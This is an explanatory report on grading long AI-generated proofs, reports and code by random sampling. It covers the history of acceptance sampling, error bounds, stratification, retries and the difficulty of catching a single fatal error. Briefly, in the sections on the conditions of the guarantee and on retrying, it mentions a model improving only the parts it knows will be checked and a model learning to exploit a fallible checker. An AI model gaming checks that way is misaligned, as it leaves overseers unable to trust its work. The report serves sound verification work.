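# Grading long AI outputs by sampling, and the error bounds it can guarantee

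## How a long output is graded from a part of it

To grade a long piece of work by sampling, a grader lists its parts, picks some at random, checks those carefully, and infers the quality of the rest. Factories have accepted and rejected goods this way since the 1920s, and financial auditors and election officials use versions of the method. Its use on AI output is newer. A language model can now produce a long proof, a research report or a whole program in less time than an expert needs to read it.

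A modest sample gives a good bound on the share of parts that are wrong, but it will usually miss a single wrong part that everything else depends on. Whether sampling suits a piece of work therefore depends largely on whether the person using it is concerned with the overall share of errors or with a single critical one.

### Why complete checking runs out

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The others need human readers, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn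 against sharing research* reports that researchers think validating the work could take years. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, who helps evaluate proofs by language models, describes errors that no human who knew the vocabulary would make. Checking is therefore slow not only because the proofs are long, but also because fluent technical prose is no sign that the writer understood the subject.

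Journals were already short of reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) compiles figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and submissions to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. In one large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, though Achim notes that this share does not measure total capacity, since the pool of reviewers may also have changed.

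*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 software developers at one company, where the technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many code changes as before, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which may mean that the code was fine or that nobody had yet found the faults.

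If writers produce k times as many manuscripts and reviewers' hours stay fixed, the time for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was, as *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) explains. A reviewer who had six hours for a paper has two when output triples. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, concludes that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, meaning that people still sign off on work without scrutinizing it.

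A tired reviewer who skims a long output is already grading it from a sample, but a bad one, because nobody knows which parts he read and he probably read the easy ones. Random sampling chooses the parts by chance and records which were chosen, which makes it possible to calculate error bounds.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem becomes credible only after mathematicians have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their work, and that human attention is too scarce for mass-produced proofs to get that treatment. No sampling plan can answer this objection, because a grade concerns correctness and doesn't help anyone understand the proof.

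### Where the method comes from

In the 1920s, Harold Dodge, an engineer at AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, wondered how many items an inspector had to check in an incoming batch of material. By 1927 he and Harry Romig had worked out tables that answered the question, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, and they published them in 1941.

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, call the batch a lot. The buyer chooses a defect rate he wants protection against, say 3%, and the chance he will tolerate of accepting a lot that bad. This chance is the *consumer's risk*, and their tables set it at 10%. Under one of their plans for a lot of 1,000 pieces, the inspector draws 170 at random, accepts the lot if at most two are defective, and otherwise inspects the rest. The *producer's risk* is the chance that a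 lot of good quality fails the sample. For a factory whose output is normally 0.45% defective, it is about 4% under this plan. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed would protect the buyer equally well, but it would send 29% of the factory's normal lots to full inspection. The inspector would then check an average of 340 pieces per lot, compared with 205 under the plan with the larger sample.

American industry was slow to take this up before the Second World War. The handbook page *Test Product for Acceptability* uses ammunition as the standard example. Testing every bullet would leave the army with none to ship, but without any testing, some might fail in battle. In 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables for Army Ordnance that assumed a continuing stream of lots from one supplier. When the supplier's quality fell below an agreed level, inspection became stricter and the supplier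 bore the cost of the returned lots.

The wartime tables grew into the military standard MIL-STD-105, which went through five versions from 1950 to 1989 (Vandenbemden, 2024, *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*). The Department of Defense dropped it in 1995. Its civilian successors are ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 in international trade.

### The terms, applied to texts and code

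The terms here are adapted slightly from factory inspection. The *artifact* is the long output being graded. A *unit* is the smallest part that the checker judges separately, and the *sampling frame* is the complete list of units from which the grader draws. The *error rate* is the share of all units in the artifact that are wrong, whether or not anyone checks them. A *fatal error* is one wrong unit that by itself makes the artifact fail its purpose. A *clean sample* is one in which the checker finds no error. The table shows each term in three invented cases.

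| Term | Proof | Report | Codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A 60-page proof of one theorem | A market study that ends in a recommendation | A payroll program |
| Unit | One inference step | One factual claim | One function |
| Sampling frame | The numbered list of all 400 steps | A list of all 600 claims, with those in tables and notes | A list of all 300 functions |
| Error rate | 8 wrong steps: 2% | 30 false claims: 5% | 9 faulty functions: 3% |
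| Fatal error | A lemma that fails in the one case the theorem needs | The wrong market size behind the recommendation | A function that pays salaries into the wrong accounts |
| Clean sample | 50 random steps, all valid | 40 random claims, all true | 30 random functions, all correct |

A unit missing from the sampling frame, the list from which units are drawn, has no chance of selection. If a proof by cases overlooks a case, for example, every written step may be correct, and the grader can then find the error only if the list includes the claim that the cases cover everything. Formal proofs can have a similar problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes work by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team, who showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution,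 so the difference may matter little. But a grader could have checked every line of that code without noticing the mismatch, because the match between code and paper is not one of the lines.

How a sample is drawn matters as much as the list it is drawn from. Leech and colleagues counted three proofs that had been withdrawn and 14 others that had needed repairs within days of the OpenAI release. These 17 are the problems that experts had found so far in the manuscripts they chose to read. Because nobody drew those manuscripts at random, dividing 17 by the 722 manuscripts to get 2.4% does not give a sound estimate of the error rate.

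### One paragraph may be one unit or twelve

A grader can choose what counts as a unit of text, just as Dodge and Romig let a piece be a part, a partial assembly or a finished product. A paragraph that makes 12 claims may count as one unit or as 12 units, one for each claim.

Suppose a report has 50 paragraphs of 12 claims each, and ten of its 600 claims are false, each in a different paragraph. The error rate is 1.7% by claims but 20% by paragraphs, if one false claim makes a paragraph count as bad. If all ten false claims were in one paragraph, the rate by claims would still be 1.7%, but the rate by paragraphs would drop to 2%. The inspection standards partly address this by letting the inspector count either the percentage of bad units or, as Vandenbemden notes, the nonconformities per 100 units. By the second count, the report has 20 false claims per 100 paragraphs wherever they fall.

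Small units take little reading to check. Fifty-nine claims amount to about five paragraphs of text, but claims drawn from all over the report are a better sample than five whole paragraphs because errors may cluster. For example, a model that misread one source can get several neighboring claims wrong. However, checking small units separately can miss errors in how they connect. Twelve true sentences can make a misleading paragraph if a "therefore" joins two unrelated ones, and a checker who sees each sentence alone will pass all twelve.

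An error rate is therefore close to meaningless unless its unit is named. The grader has to choose the unit before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward can change the grade by a factor of twelve.

### Lamps in a crate and steps in an argument

Many of the conditions that Dodge and Romig state for using their tables hold for a text: the pieces come from a common source, each one passes or fails, the draw is random, and inspection leaves the piece intact, whereas test-firing a bullet uses it up.

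Other conditions of Dodge and Romig's theory fit long AI outputs badly. The theory assumes that the inspector never overlooks a defect, which is hard to do on page 150 of an algebraic argument. It also assumes that the pieces are similar and made under the same conditions, but the steps of a proof range from trivial to very hard. (Where quality differs between portions of a lot, Dodge and Romig advise sampling each portion in proportion to its size.) Finally, when a lot fails, someone inspects all of it. A grader who samples because they can't check everything can't do this, so an artifact that fails has to go back to whoever produced it.

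The largest difference is that lamps in a crate do not depend on one another, so ten dim lamps out of 1,000 have no effect on the other 990. In an argument, step 212 may rely on step 40. If step 40 is wrong, every step that relies on it is unsupported, even if each later step follows correctly from the ones before it. Whole documents can also depend on one another. In OpenAI's release, a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

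Sampling theory still applies when the parts of an output depend on one another. All the chance in the calculation comes from the grader's random draw, so the likely number of wrong units in the sample depends on how many there are in the frame, not on how they are connected. But when units are connected, the share that are wrong is no longer a reliable measure of how much the whole is worth. A buyer with 1% dim lamps has lost about 1% of his light, while an argument with 1% wrong steps may have lost nothing, if they are all in a side remark, or may have lost its conclusion.

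Dodge and Romig write that their sampling does not aim to ensure that every piece conforms, and that it may not suit characteristics of vital importance where full inspection is feasible. A factory engineer usually knows which characteristics are vital, but the reader of a long proof often has to follow the argument to find out.

### Two questions and a running example

A grade may tell readers what share of an artifact is wrong, or whether they can rely on the whole. The share is nearly all they need for a directory of 600 addresses, but it is rarely enough for a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's proofs to turn out correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That forecast is useful for judging how good the model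 is at mathematics, but it gives little help to someone who wants to build on a particular theorem.

This report uses the following example throughout. A model has written an argument in 400 numbered steps, and somebody wants to act on its conclusion. A competent reader needs ten minutes per step, or about 67 hours for the whole argument. She has ten hours, which is enough for 59 steps. She picks 59 different steps at random, checks them, and finds no errors, leaving the other 341 unread.

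She counts a step as wrong only if it doesn't follow from the earlier steps it cites, which she takes as given. She could instead ask whether each step is fully established. One bad step near the beginning might then make most of the later ones wrong too, and almost any sample would reveal the problem. But to judge step 300 this way, she would have to check everything it rests on, which may be most of the argument, and sampling would no longer save her any work. Judging each step only against the steps it cites avoids that work, but a fatal step then counts as just one wrong step in 400. Her 59 clean steps will let her put an upper limit on the share of wrong steps, but a sample of that size would probably miss a single fatal step.

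## Bounding the share of errors from a sample

The reader with ten hours checked 59 of the 400 steps and found nothing wrong. To bound the share of all steps that could still be wrong, suppose for now that the argument is so long that taking out a few steps does not change that share. If a share p of the steps is wrong, a random step is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random steps are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n.

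With a tenth of the steps wrong, 59 clean draws would happen about once in 500 attempts, so the reader can dismiss that possibility. With 1% wrong they would happen more than half the time, so she can't dismiss that one. She needs a cutoff, and the usual one is 5%. She rules out every error rate that would have given her a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

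p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 59 clean units the limit is 4.95%, and for 299 it is just under 1%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30, as a reminder of what a complication rate of zero means. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct has shown only that the risk is below about 3%. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many checks, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean units.

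### What the 95% refers to

The reader can now say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the steps are wrong. This means that if she repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals she computed would contain the true rate (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*). The 95% is not the probability that this particular argument is good.

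Suppose a model writes 1,000 arguments of 400 steps each, and 24 steps (6%) in every argument are wrong. A reader who samples 59 steps from each argument will find no errors in about 19 of the samples. She will accept those 19 arguments and wrongly report that each has an error rate below 5%. The method's guarantee still holds, because she is misled about only 19 of the 1,000 arguments, even though she is wrong about every argument she accepts.

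To get the probability that one argument is good, she would have to say beforehand how good such arguments usually are. If she thought every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 59 clean steps she should expect a rate of about 1.6%, well under the 5% limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the 95% limit in later calculations, to be careful, may make worse decisions. For example, a buyer who compares two clean reports by their limits will prefer the one with more checks.

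### Why length hardly matters

In a real argument of 400 steps, each draw changes what is left, because nobody checks the same step twice. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which counts the possible samples. If D of N units are wrong, a sample of n misses all of them with probability

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the running example it is easier to follow the wrong steps one at a time. The first escapes the sample with probability 341/400, the second then escapes with probability 340/399, and so on. For 18 wrong steps the product is 5.3%, and for 19 it is 4.5%. So the reader can exclude 19 wrong steps but not 18, and her exact limit is 18 out of 400, or 4.5%.

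The table gives the same limit for 59 clean units from artifacts of other lengths.

| Units in the artifact | Most that can be wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 18 | 4.5% |
| 4,000 | 196 | 4.9% |
| 40,000 | 1,978 | 4.9% |

An artifact a hundred times longer needs almost no extra checking to bound its error rate at the same percentage, because the chance that a randomly drawn unit is wrong depends on the share of wrong units, not their number. But the same percentage allows more errors in a longer artifact, so a 4.9% bound can still leave many errors in a very long one.

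Klie and colleagues, who apply acceptance sampling to hand-labeled datasets, find that lot size makes little difference above about 1,000. For smaller lots they advise against the simpler formula, which statisticians usually consider safe only when the sample is under a tenth of the lot. The reader's sample is 15% of her lot. The simpler formula overstates the required sample more when the limit on errors is lower. To show that at most 1% of 400 steps are wrong, she needs to check 180 steps and find no errors, whereas the simpler formula gives 299. Checking 180 steps would still take her 30 hours.

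### When the sample contains errors

If she finds an error, she calculates, for each possible number of wrong steps, how likely her sample was to contain no more errors than she found. She again excludes every number that gives a probability under 5%. With one error among her 59 steps, the limit rises from 18 wrong steps to 29, or 7.3% of all steps. With two, it rises to 39, or 9.8%, although only 3.4% of the steps she checked were wrong.

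Statistical software often prints a two-sided interval, which splits the allowed 5% chance of missing the true error share between a lower and an upper limit. For 59 clean units from a very long artifact, its upper limit is about 6.1%, compared with 4.95% for a one-sided bound, so graders should state which kind they use. The interval in many textbooks, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, is useless here because it runs from 0% to 0% for a clean sample. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact calculation, which tends to give intervals slightly wider than necessary. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a method for exact intervals that are shortest on average.

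*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of dataset publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Most of those rates came from samples, with a median size of 200. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 200 from a batch of 1,000 leaves a margin of nearly three percentage points either way, by the paper's calculation, and a sample of 100 leaves about four.

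### A plan and its curve

Someone who only has to accept or reject an artifact can set the rule in advance. A sampling plan specifies the number of units to check and the *acceptance number*, which is the most errors the sample may contain for the artifact to pass. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan of 52 checks with an acceptance number of three. The table compares how often artifacts of different quality pass under that plan and under the reader's own plan of 59 checks with no errors allowed. Both columns assume an artifact much longer than the sample.

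| Share of units wrong | Accepted: 52 checks, up to 3 errors | Accepted: 59 checks, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 55% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 30% |
| 3% | 93.0% | 17% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 4.8% |
| 7% | 50.2% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| 12% | 11.5% | 0.05% |

A graph of either column is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*, which shows both kinds of risk. If the two sides agree that 2% is good quality, the producer's risk under the NIST plan, the chance that such an artifact fails, is 2%. If they agree that 12% is bad, the consumer's risk, the chance that such an artifact passes, is 11.5%. Inspectors usually aim for a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*.

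The plan that allows no errors protects the user far better, but it also rejects 45% of artifacts in which only 1% of units are wrong. That makes it a poor rule for ordinary reports, where a few slips are normal. The NIST plan is too lenient instead, passing nearly three quarters of artifacts with 5% wrong. Making the curve steeper takes more checks. In one example from the textbook chapter, a plan for a lot of 500 has to accept 95% of lots with 5% defective and only 20% of lots at some worse level. The plan needs 51 checks if that worse level is 15%, but 226, nearly half the lot, if it is 8%.

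Klie and colleagues tested such plans on two datasets whose error rates other researchers had already measured, simulating 1,000 inspections for each. Their strict plan was designed to accept lots with 1% wrong and reject lots with 3% wrong. It rejected nearly every sample from a set of sentences with marked names, in which 6.4% of the sentences had errors. The verdicts were mixed on a set of film reviews with 2.0% wrong, as expected for a rate between the two targets. The plan needed 585 checks on the first dataset, while a rule that lets the inspector stop early needed about 92 on average. Election auditors also use rules that allow early stopping.

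### Splitting the artifact into strata

Errors are rarely spread evenly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. A grader who expects such differences can divide the sampling frame into groups, called *strata*, and draw a separate random sample from each.

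Take the market study with 600 claims, of which 500 are in the prose and 100 in tables. Suppose 10 of the prose claims are false (2%) and 20 of the table claims (20%), so that the true error rate is 5%. The grader can afford 60 checks. She estimates the overall rate by weighting each stratum's result by its size:

estimate = (500/600) × share wrong in prose sample + (100/600) × share wrong in table sample

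If N_j is the size of a stratum, n_j the number of checks in it and S_j² the variance of right and wrong within it, the variance of this estimate is

Σ (N_j/N)² × (1 − n_j/N_j) × S_j²/n_j

The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the distance by which the estimate typically misses the true rate.

| How she spends 60 checks | Prose | Tables | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
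| One random sample, no strata | left to chance | left to chance | 2.7 points |
| In proportion to size | 50 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| Equally | 30 | 30 | 2.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 38 | 22 | 2.2 points |

Neyman allocation gives each stratum checks in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, which is the square root of p(1 − p) for a stratum with error rate p. Larger strata get more checks, and so do strata with error rates closer to 50%, where the outcome of each check is harder to predict. Without strata, the grader would need 84 checks to match the precision of Neyman allocation. She doesn't know the error rates beforehand, so she has to guess or estimate them from a small first round of checks.

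She needs to apply the weights. If she instead divided the number of errors she found by 60, the extra checks on tables would raise her estimate to about 8.6% on average, when the true rate is 5%.

In this report an equal split does nearly as well as the best one, but this is not always so. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions into strata by the model's stated confidence. They simulated audits of 200 answers, 5,000 times for each way of dividing the checks. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points with equal shares, 2.46 with proportional shares and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. A few strata held most of the answers, so the equal split used many checks on strata that hardly affected the total. The model's stated confidence was often too high, but this did no harm because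 Choi and colleagues used it only to sort the answers, not to judge whether they were right.

They also derive a guarantee that holds whatever the error rates in the strata are. If each stratum gets checks in proportion to its size, 738 checks are always enough to be 95% sure that the estimate is within five points of the truth. The formula ignores the length of the artifact, so fewer checks are often enough. The figure of 738 doesn't help with the market study, which has only 600 claims.

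When the grader finds no errors in any stratum, combining the strata's separate limits gives an overly pessimistic limit for the whole. Suppose she checks 50 prose claims and 10 table claims and all are true. The simple formula gives limits of 5.8% for the prose and 25.9% for the tables, and their weighted sum is 9.2%. But if both strata were at their limits, the probability of finding no errors in either would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is far stricter than the 5% she intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as pessimism that compounds when people combine rule-of-three limits. Since she divided the checks in proportion to the strata's sizes, she can treat them as one sample of 60 with no errors and report a limit of 4.9% for the whole. The limit for the tables alone is still 25.9%.

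### The conditions of the guarantee

All of these limits assume that every unit is in the sampling frame and that the sample is purely random. They also assume that the checker recognizes wrong units, which is often untrue and needs separate treatment.

The artifact must be final before anyone draws the sample. If the model that wrote the argument has access to the list of 59 steps the reader will check, it can improve only those. Innocent edits are also a problem, because if somebody rewrites step 212, the old sample does not cover the new version.

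The reader also has to check every step she draws, including the hard ones. Suppose that 40 of the 400 steps are too hard to judge in ten minutes, and that she replaces any of these she draws with another step. All 40 could be wrong and her sample could still show no errors. Her result then covers only the other 360 steps, of which up to 16 may be wrong, so the total could be 56 wrong steps, or 14%, when she believes the limit is 18. The safe course is to keep the hard step and count it as an error if she can't settle it. One such step raises her limit to 29, but that limit is valid.

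Another mistake is to draw whole passages and count the small units inside them as if each had been drawn separately. Both Klie and colleagues and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* caution that the standard calculations assume independent units, which they often aren't in real data. Clustered errors don't undermine a random sample of single claims, but they can make a sample of whole paragraphs much less reliable. If an output has 50 paragraphs of 12 claims each, and five paragraphs are entirely false and the rest entirely true, 60 claims drawn at random would miss every error about 0.1% of the time. Five paragraphs drawn at random also contain 60 claims, but they would miss every error 58% of the time, because the sample is five paragraphs, not 60 independent claims.

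### Trying again until it passes

A 5% risk of passing a bad artifact applies to a single attempt. If somebody submits the artifact 14 times, with a fresh sample each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. After 45 attempts it is 90%. The calculation is the same if each attempt is a new artifact of equally bad quality, which is the realistic case for a language model because it can write another version in minutes.

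A factory is protected against this if it inspects failed lots in full and replaces the bad pieces, but regenerating a failed text offers no such protection. Suppose every incoming lot of 10,000 pieces is 12% defective, and the factory uses the plan that checks 52 pieces and accepts up to three errors. NIST calculates that the goods leaving inspection will be only 1.4% defective on average, because most lots fail and have their defective pieces replaced. Now suppose a model writes artifacts with 12% of units wrong, and the grader discards each failure and asks for another. After about nine tries one will pass, but 12% of its units will still be wrong.

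The grader can correct for repeated attempts by counting them and making each one harder to pass. If she allows 14 tries and wants to keep the total risk at 5%, each try may carry a risk of only 5%/14, or 0.36%. She then needs 110 clean units per try, instead of 59, to rule out a 5% error rate. This works only if she knows about all the attempts. A producer who privately runs the same kind of check and submits only the winner has used up the 5% risk before she starts.

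Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on code. They let models write solutions to short programming tasks until one passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which of the passing programs were correct. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few tries, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with computing treated as free. The models came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, which are now old, and the tests stayed the same between attempts. The same flaw is less likely to pass repeatedly if each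 attempt is checked on a fresh random sample. Still, with any check that sometimes passes bad work, more attempts give bad work more chances to pass.

Training raises the same problem on a larger scale. Developers often build training data for reasoning models by generating many answers and keeping those that pass a check. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the false passes then enter the data as correct examples. They also warn that a model trained on a fallible checker's verdicts may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. In that case the 5% would rise during training, and a plan designed for the original model would no longer have its stated risk.

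### After the repairs

The error limit must be based on the sample as it was before any errors were fixed. Suppose the reader finds two wrong steps among her 59 and the model corrects both. Her limit for the original argument is still 39 errors, not the 18 she could have reported if the sample had contained none. The corrections remove two of the 39, which leaves up to 37 among the 341 unread steps, or 10.9% of them.

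If the sample contains no errors, any errors in the artifact must be in the unread part, so the error rate there can be somewhat higher than the limit for the whole. Eighteen wrong steps are 4.5% of all 400 steps but 5.3% of the 341 unread ones. The difference is small here, but it grows as the sample takes up more of the artifact.

Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, examined acceptance sampling for goods that testing uses up, such as seeds. The buyer receives only the untested items, but the plans in the international standard ISO 2859-2 limit the risk for the whole lot. The usual hypergeometric formula can't simply be applied to the remainder, because the number of bad items left depends on how many the sample removed. Bernburg and Klauenberg therefore assumed that every number of bad items was equally likely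 before sampling, and calculated the probability that the remainder is unsatisfactory given that the sample passed.

For a quality limit of 2%, the standard requires the inspector to test 50 items from a lot of 90 and accept the lot if all 50 are good. If they are, the probability that more than 2% of the remaining 40 are bad is 44%, although the plan is meant to keep the buyer's risk near 10%. The 44% depends on what the buyer assumes about the lot before testing, and a buyer who trusts the supplier would get a lower figure. The probability is so high partly because 2% of 40 is less than one item, so a single bad item exceeds the limit.

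## Why a clean sample says little about a single fatal error

The limits in the previous section apply to the number of wrong units, so they are useful only to someone who knows how much loss those units cause. A buyer who plants 40 untested seeds loses one plant if one seed is bad, but a reader of the 400-step argument may be unable to rely on its conclusion if one step is wrong.

### Three ways errors add up

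In a directory of 600 addresses, each wrong entry misleads whoever looks it up, so the loss is roughly proportional to the number of wrong entries. A limit on the error rate therefore also limits the loss.

Other conclusions hold until the errors reach a certain number. Suppose a model sorts 400 customer comments and reports that 230 customers prefer a new design and 170 the old one. Correcting one misread comment narrows the lead by at most two, so the new design stays ahead unless at least 30 comments are wrong. A conclusion's *margin* is the amount of error it can tolerate before it changes. Election auditors also work with margins. If a grader checks 59 of the comments and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that at most 18 of the 400 are wrong, which is well within the margin.

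A proof is usually *conjunctive*, meaning it holds only if every step is right. Its margin for error is zero, because a single wrong sign can invalidate it.

In the last two cases, the grader has to rule out the smallest number of errors that would change the conclusion. The table shows how hard this is for an artifact of 400 units.

| Wrong units needed to change the conclusion | Chance that 59 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
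|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7% | 37 |
| 19 | 4.5% | 58 |
| 10 | 20% | 103 |
| 5 | 45% | 180 |
| 2 | 73% | 311 |
| 1 | 85% | 380 |

In real arguments, the conclusion rarely depends on every step. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed an error. An error count treats the faulty lemmas in two of these papers alike, although their effects differed. In a paper on real algebraic surfaces, the author found that the proof of Lemma 5 was wrong and no longer knew whether the main result was true. In a paper on dynamical systems, the author corrected a calculation in Lemma 4.1 and the main results stayed the same.

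### The argument step by step

The case against sampling for fatal errors has four premises:

1. One wrong unit is enough to make the artifact fail.
2. An artifact that is otherwise correct may contain exactly one such unit.
3. The grader doesn't know where it would be, so she draws b of the n units at random.
4. An artifact with no errors always gives a clean sample.

The grader's chance of drawing the one fatal unit is b/n, the same as for any other unit. If she samples 59 of 400 steps, that chance is 14.75%. She would get a clean sample about 85% of the time from an argument with one fatal step and 100% of the time from a sound one. A clean sample is only 1.17 times as likely when the argument is sound, so it is very weak evidence of soundness.

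The *detection probability* is the chance that the sample contains at least one of the errors present. To raise it to 95%, she has to check 95% of the steps. That is 380 steps, which take 63 hours to read, compared with 67 hours for all of them.

A single fatal error is harder to find by sampling in a longer artifact, although length hardly affects the limit on the error rate. Checking 59 steps would find the fatal step 1.5% of the time in an argument of 4,000 steps, and 0.15% of the time in one of 40,000. The chance falls because there is still only one fatal step, whereas at a fixed error rate the number of wrong steps grows with the argument's length.

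If there are f errors, the chance of missing all of them is C(n − f, b)/C(n, b), which is about e^(−bf/n) when both the sample and the number of errors are small compared with the artifact. The grader should expect bf/n errors in her sample. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, she needs to expect about three errors to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is the rule of three again. If the artifact has only one error, she can never expect more than one in the sample, even if she checks every unit. The approximation fails when she checks a large share of the units, so she has to use the exact chance of finding the error, which is b/n.

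### Making the error rate low enough

The problem would go away if the reader could show that the model's error rate is so low that the argument probably contains no errors. Suppose the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that all N steps are right is then (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN), as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows in its analysis of step-by-step reasoning.

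| Error rate per step | Chance that all 400 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 67% |
| 0.013% | 95% |

For a 400-step argument to have a 95% chance of being free of errors, the model may get only about one step in 7,800 wrong. To show an error rate that low with 95% confidence, a reader would need a sample of about 23,400 steps, all correct. If she checked all 400 steps in her argument and found no errors, she could only conclude that the model's error rate is below about 0.75%, and she would no longer need the rate because she would have checked the whole argument.

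*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces this way of multiplying probabilities to David Hume and points out that with one error per 1,000 steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not. Taken literally, this would mean that mathematicians have less reason to believe long proofs than ordinary facts.

Viteri and DeDeo answer that a proof is a network in which several routes can lead to the same claim. At one error per 1,000 steps, a single chain of 400 steps fails 33% of the time. If the steps instead form two separate chains of 200, each sufficient to establish the conclusion, both chains fail only 3.3% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo modeled how belief would spread through 48 computer-assisted proofs and four historical texts. In most of them, belief in the final theorem came close to certainty even when one inference in a hundred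 was unreliable.

This reply denies the first premise, that one wrong unit is enough. It succeeds when an argument has a second route to its conclusion, because the argument can then survive an error in one of them. But many arguments have some steps that every route passes through, and an error there is still fatal. Viteri and DeDeo also caution that their model describes how people come to believe a proof, and that a proof with a logical error could produce the same confidence.

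### What a pass is worth

The reader would really like to know how likely the argument is to be sound now that it has passed. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the *Predictive Value of Pass*, or PVP. If p is the probability that the artifact was reliable before anyone checked it, and q is the chance that an unreliable one passes, Bayes' rule gives

PVP = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

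Here q is the same miss probability as before, 0.8525. If the reader initially thought her argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one fatal step, then p is 0.5 and the PVP is 54%, so ten hours of careful reading have raised her confidence that the argument is sound by only four percentage points.

Whether 54% is enough depends on the stakes. If acting on a sound artifact gains V and acting on an unreliable one loses L, Bańka and Chudziak show that she should act only when the PVP is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%. At 54%, she should act only if the loss is no more than about 1.17 times the gain.

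They tested the model on two public collections of labeled claims, FEVEROUS, which uses text and tables as evidence, and FEVER, which uses only text. From these they built artificial documents of 10, 20, 40 or 80 claims. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, while unreliable ones also contained one, two or five claims that the evidence refuted or didn't settle. For each setting they built 1,000 documents of each type and simulated 20 audits of every document, drawing three, five or ten claims at random. They used the collections' labels in place of a checker that makes no errors, and assumed beforehand that half the documents were reliable.

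The table gives the formula's values for five checks and two bad claims.

| Claims in the document | Share of claims that are bad | Unreliable documents that pass | All documents that pass | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 22% | 61% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 10% | 55% | 78% | 0.64 |
| 40 | 5% | 76% | 88% | 0.57 |
| 80 | 2.5% | 88% | 94% | 0.53 |

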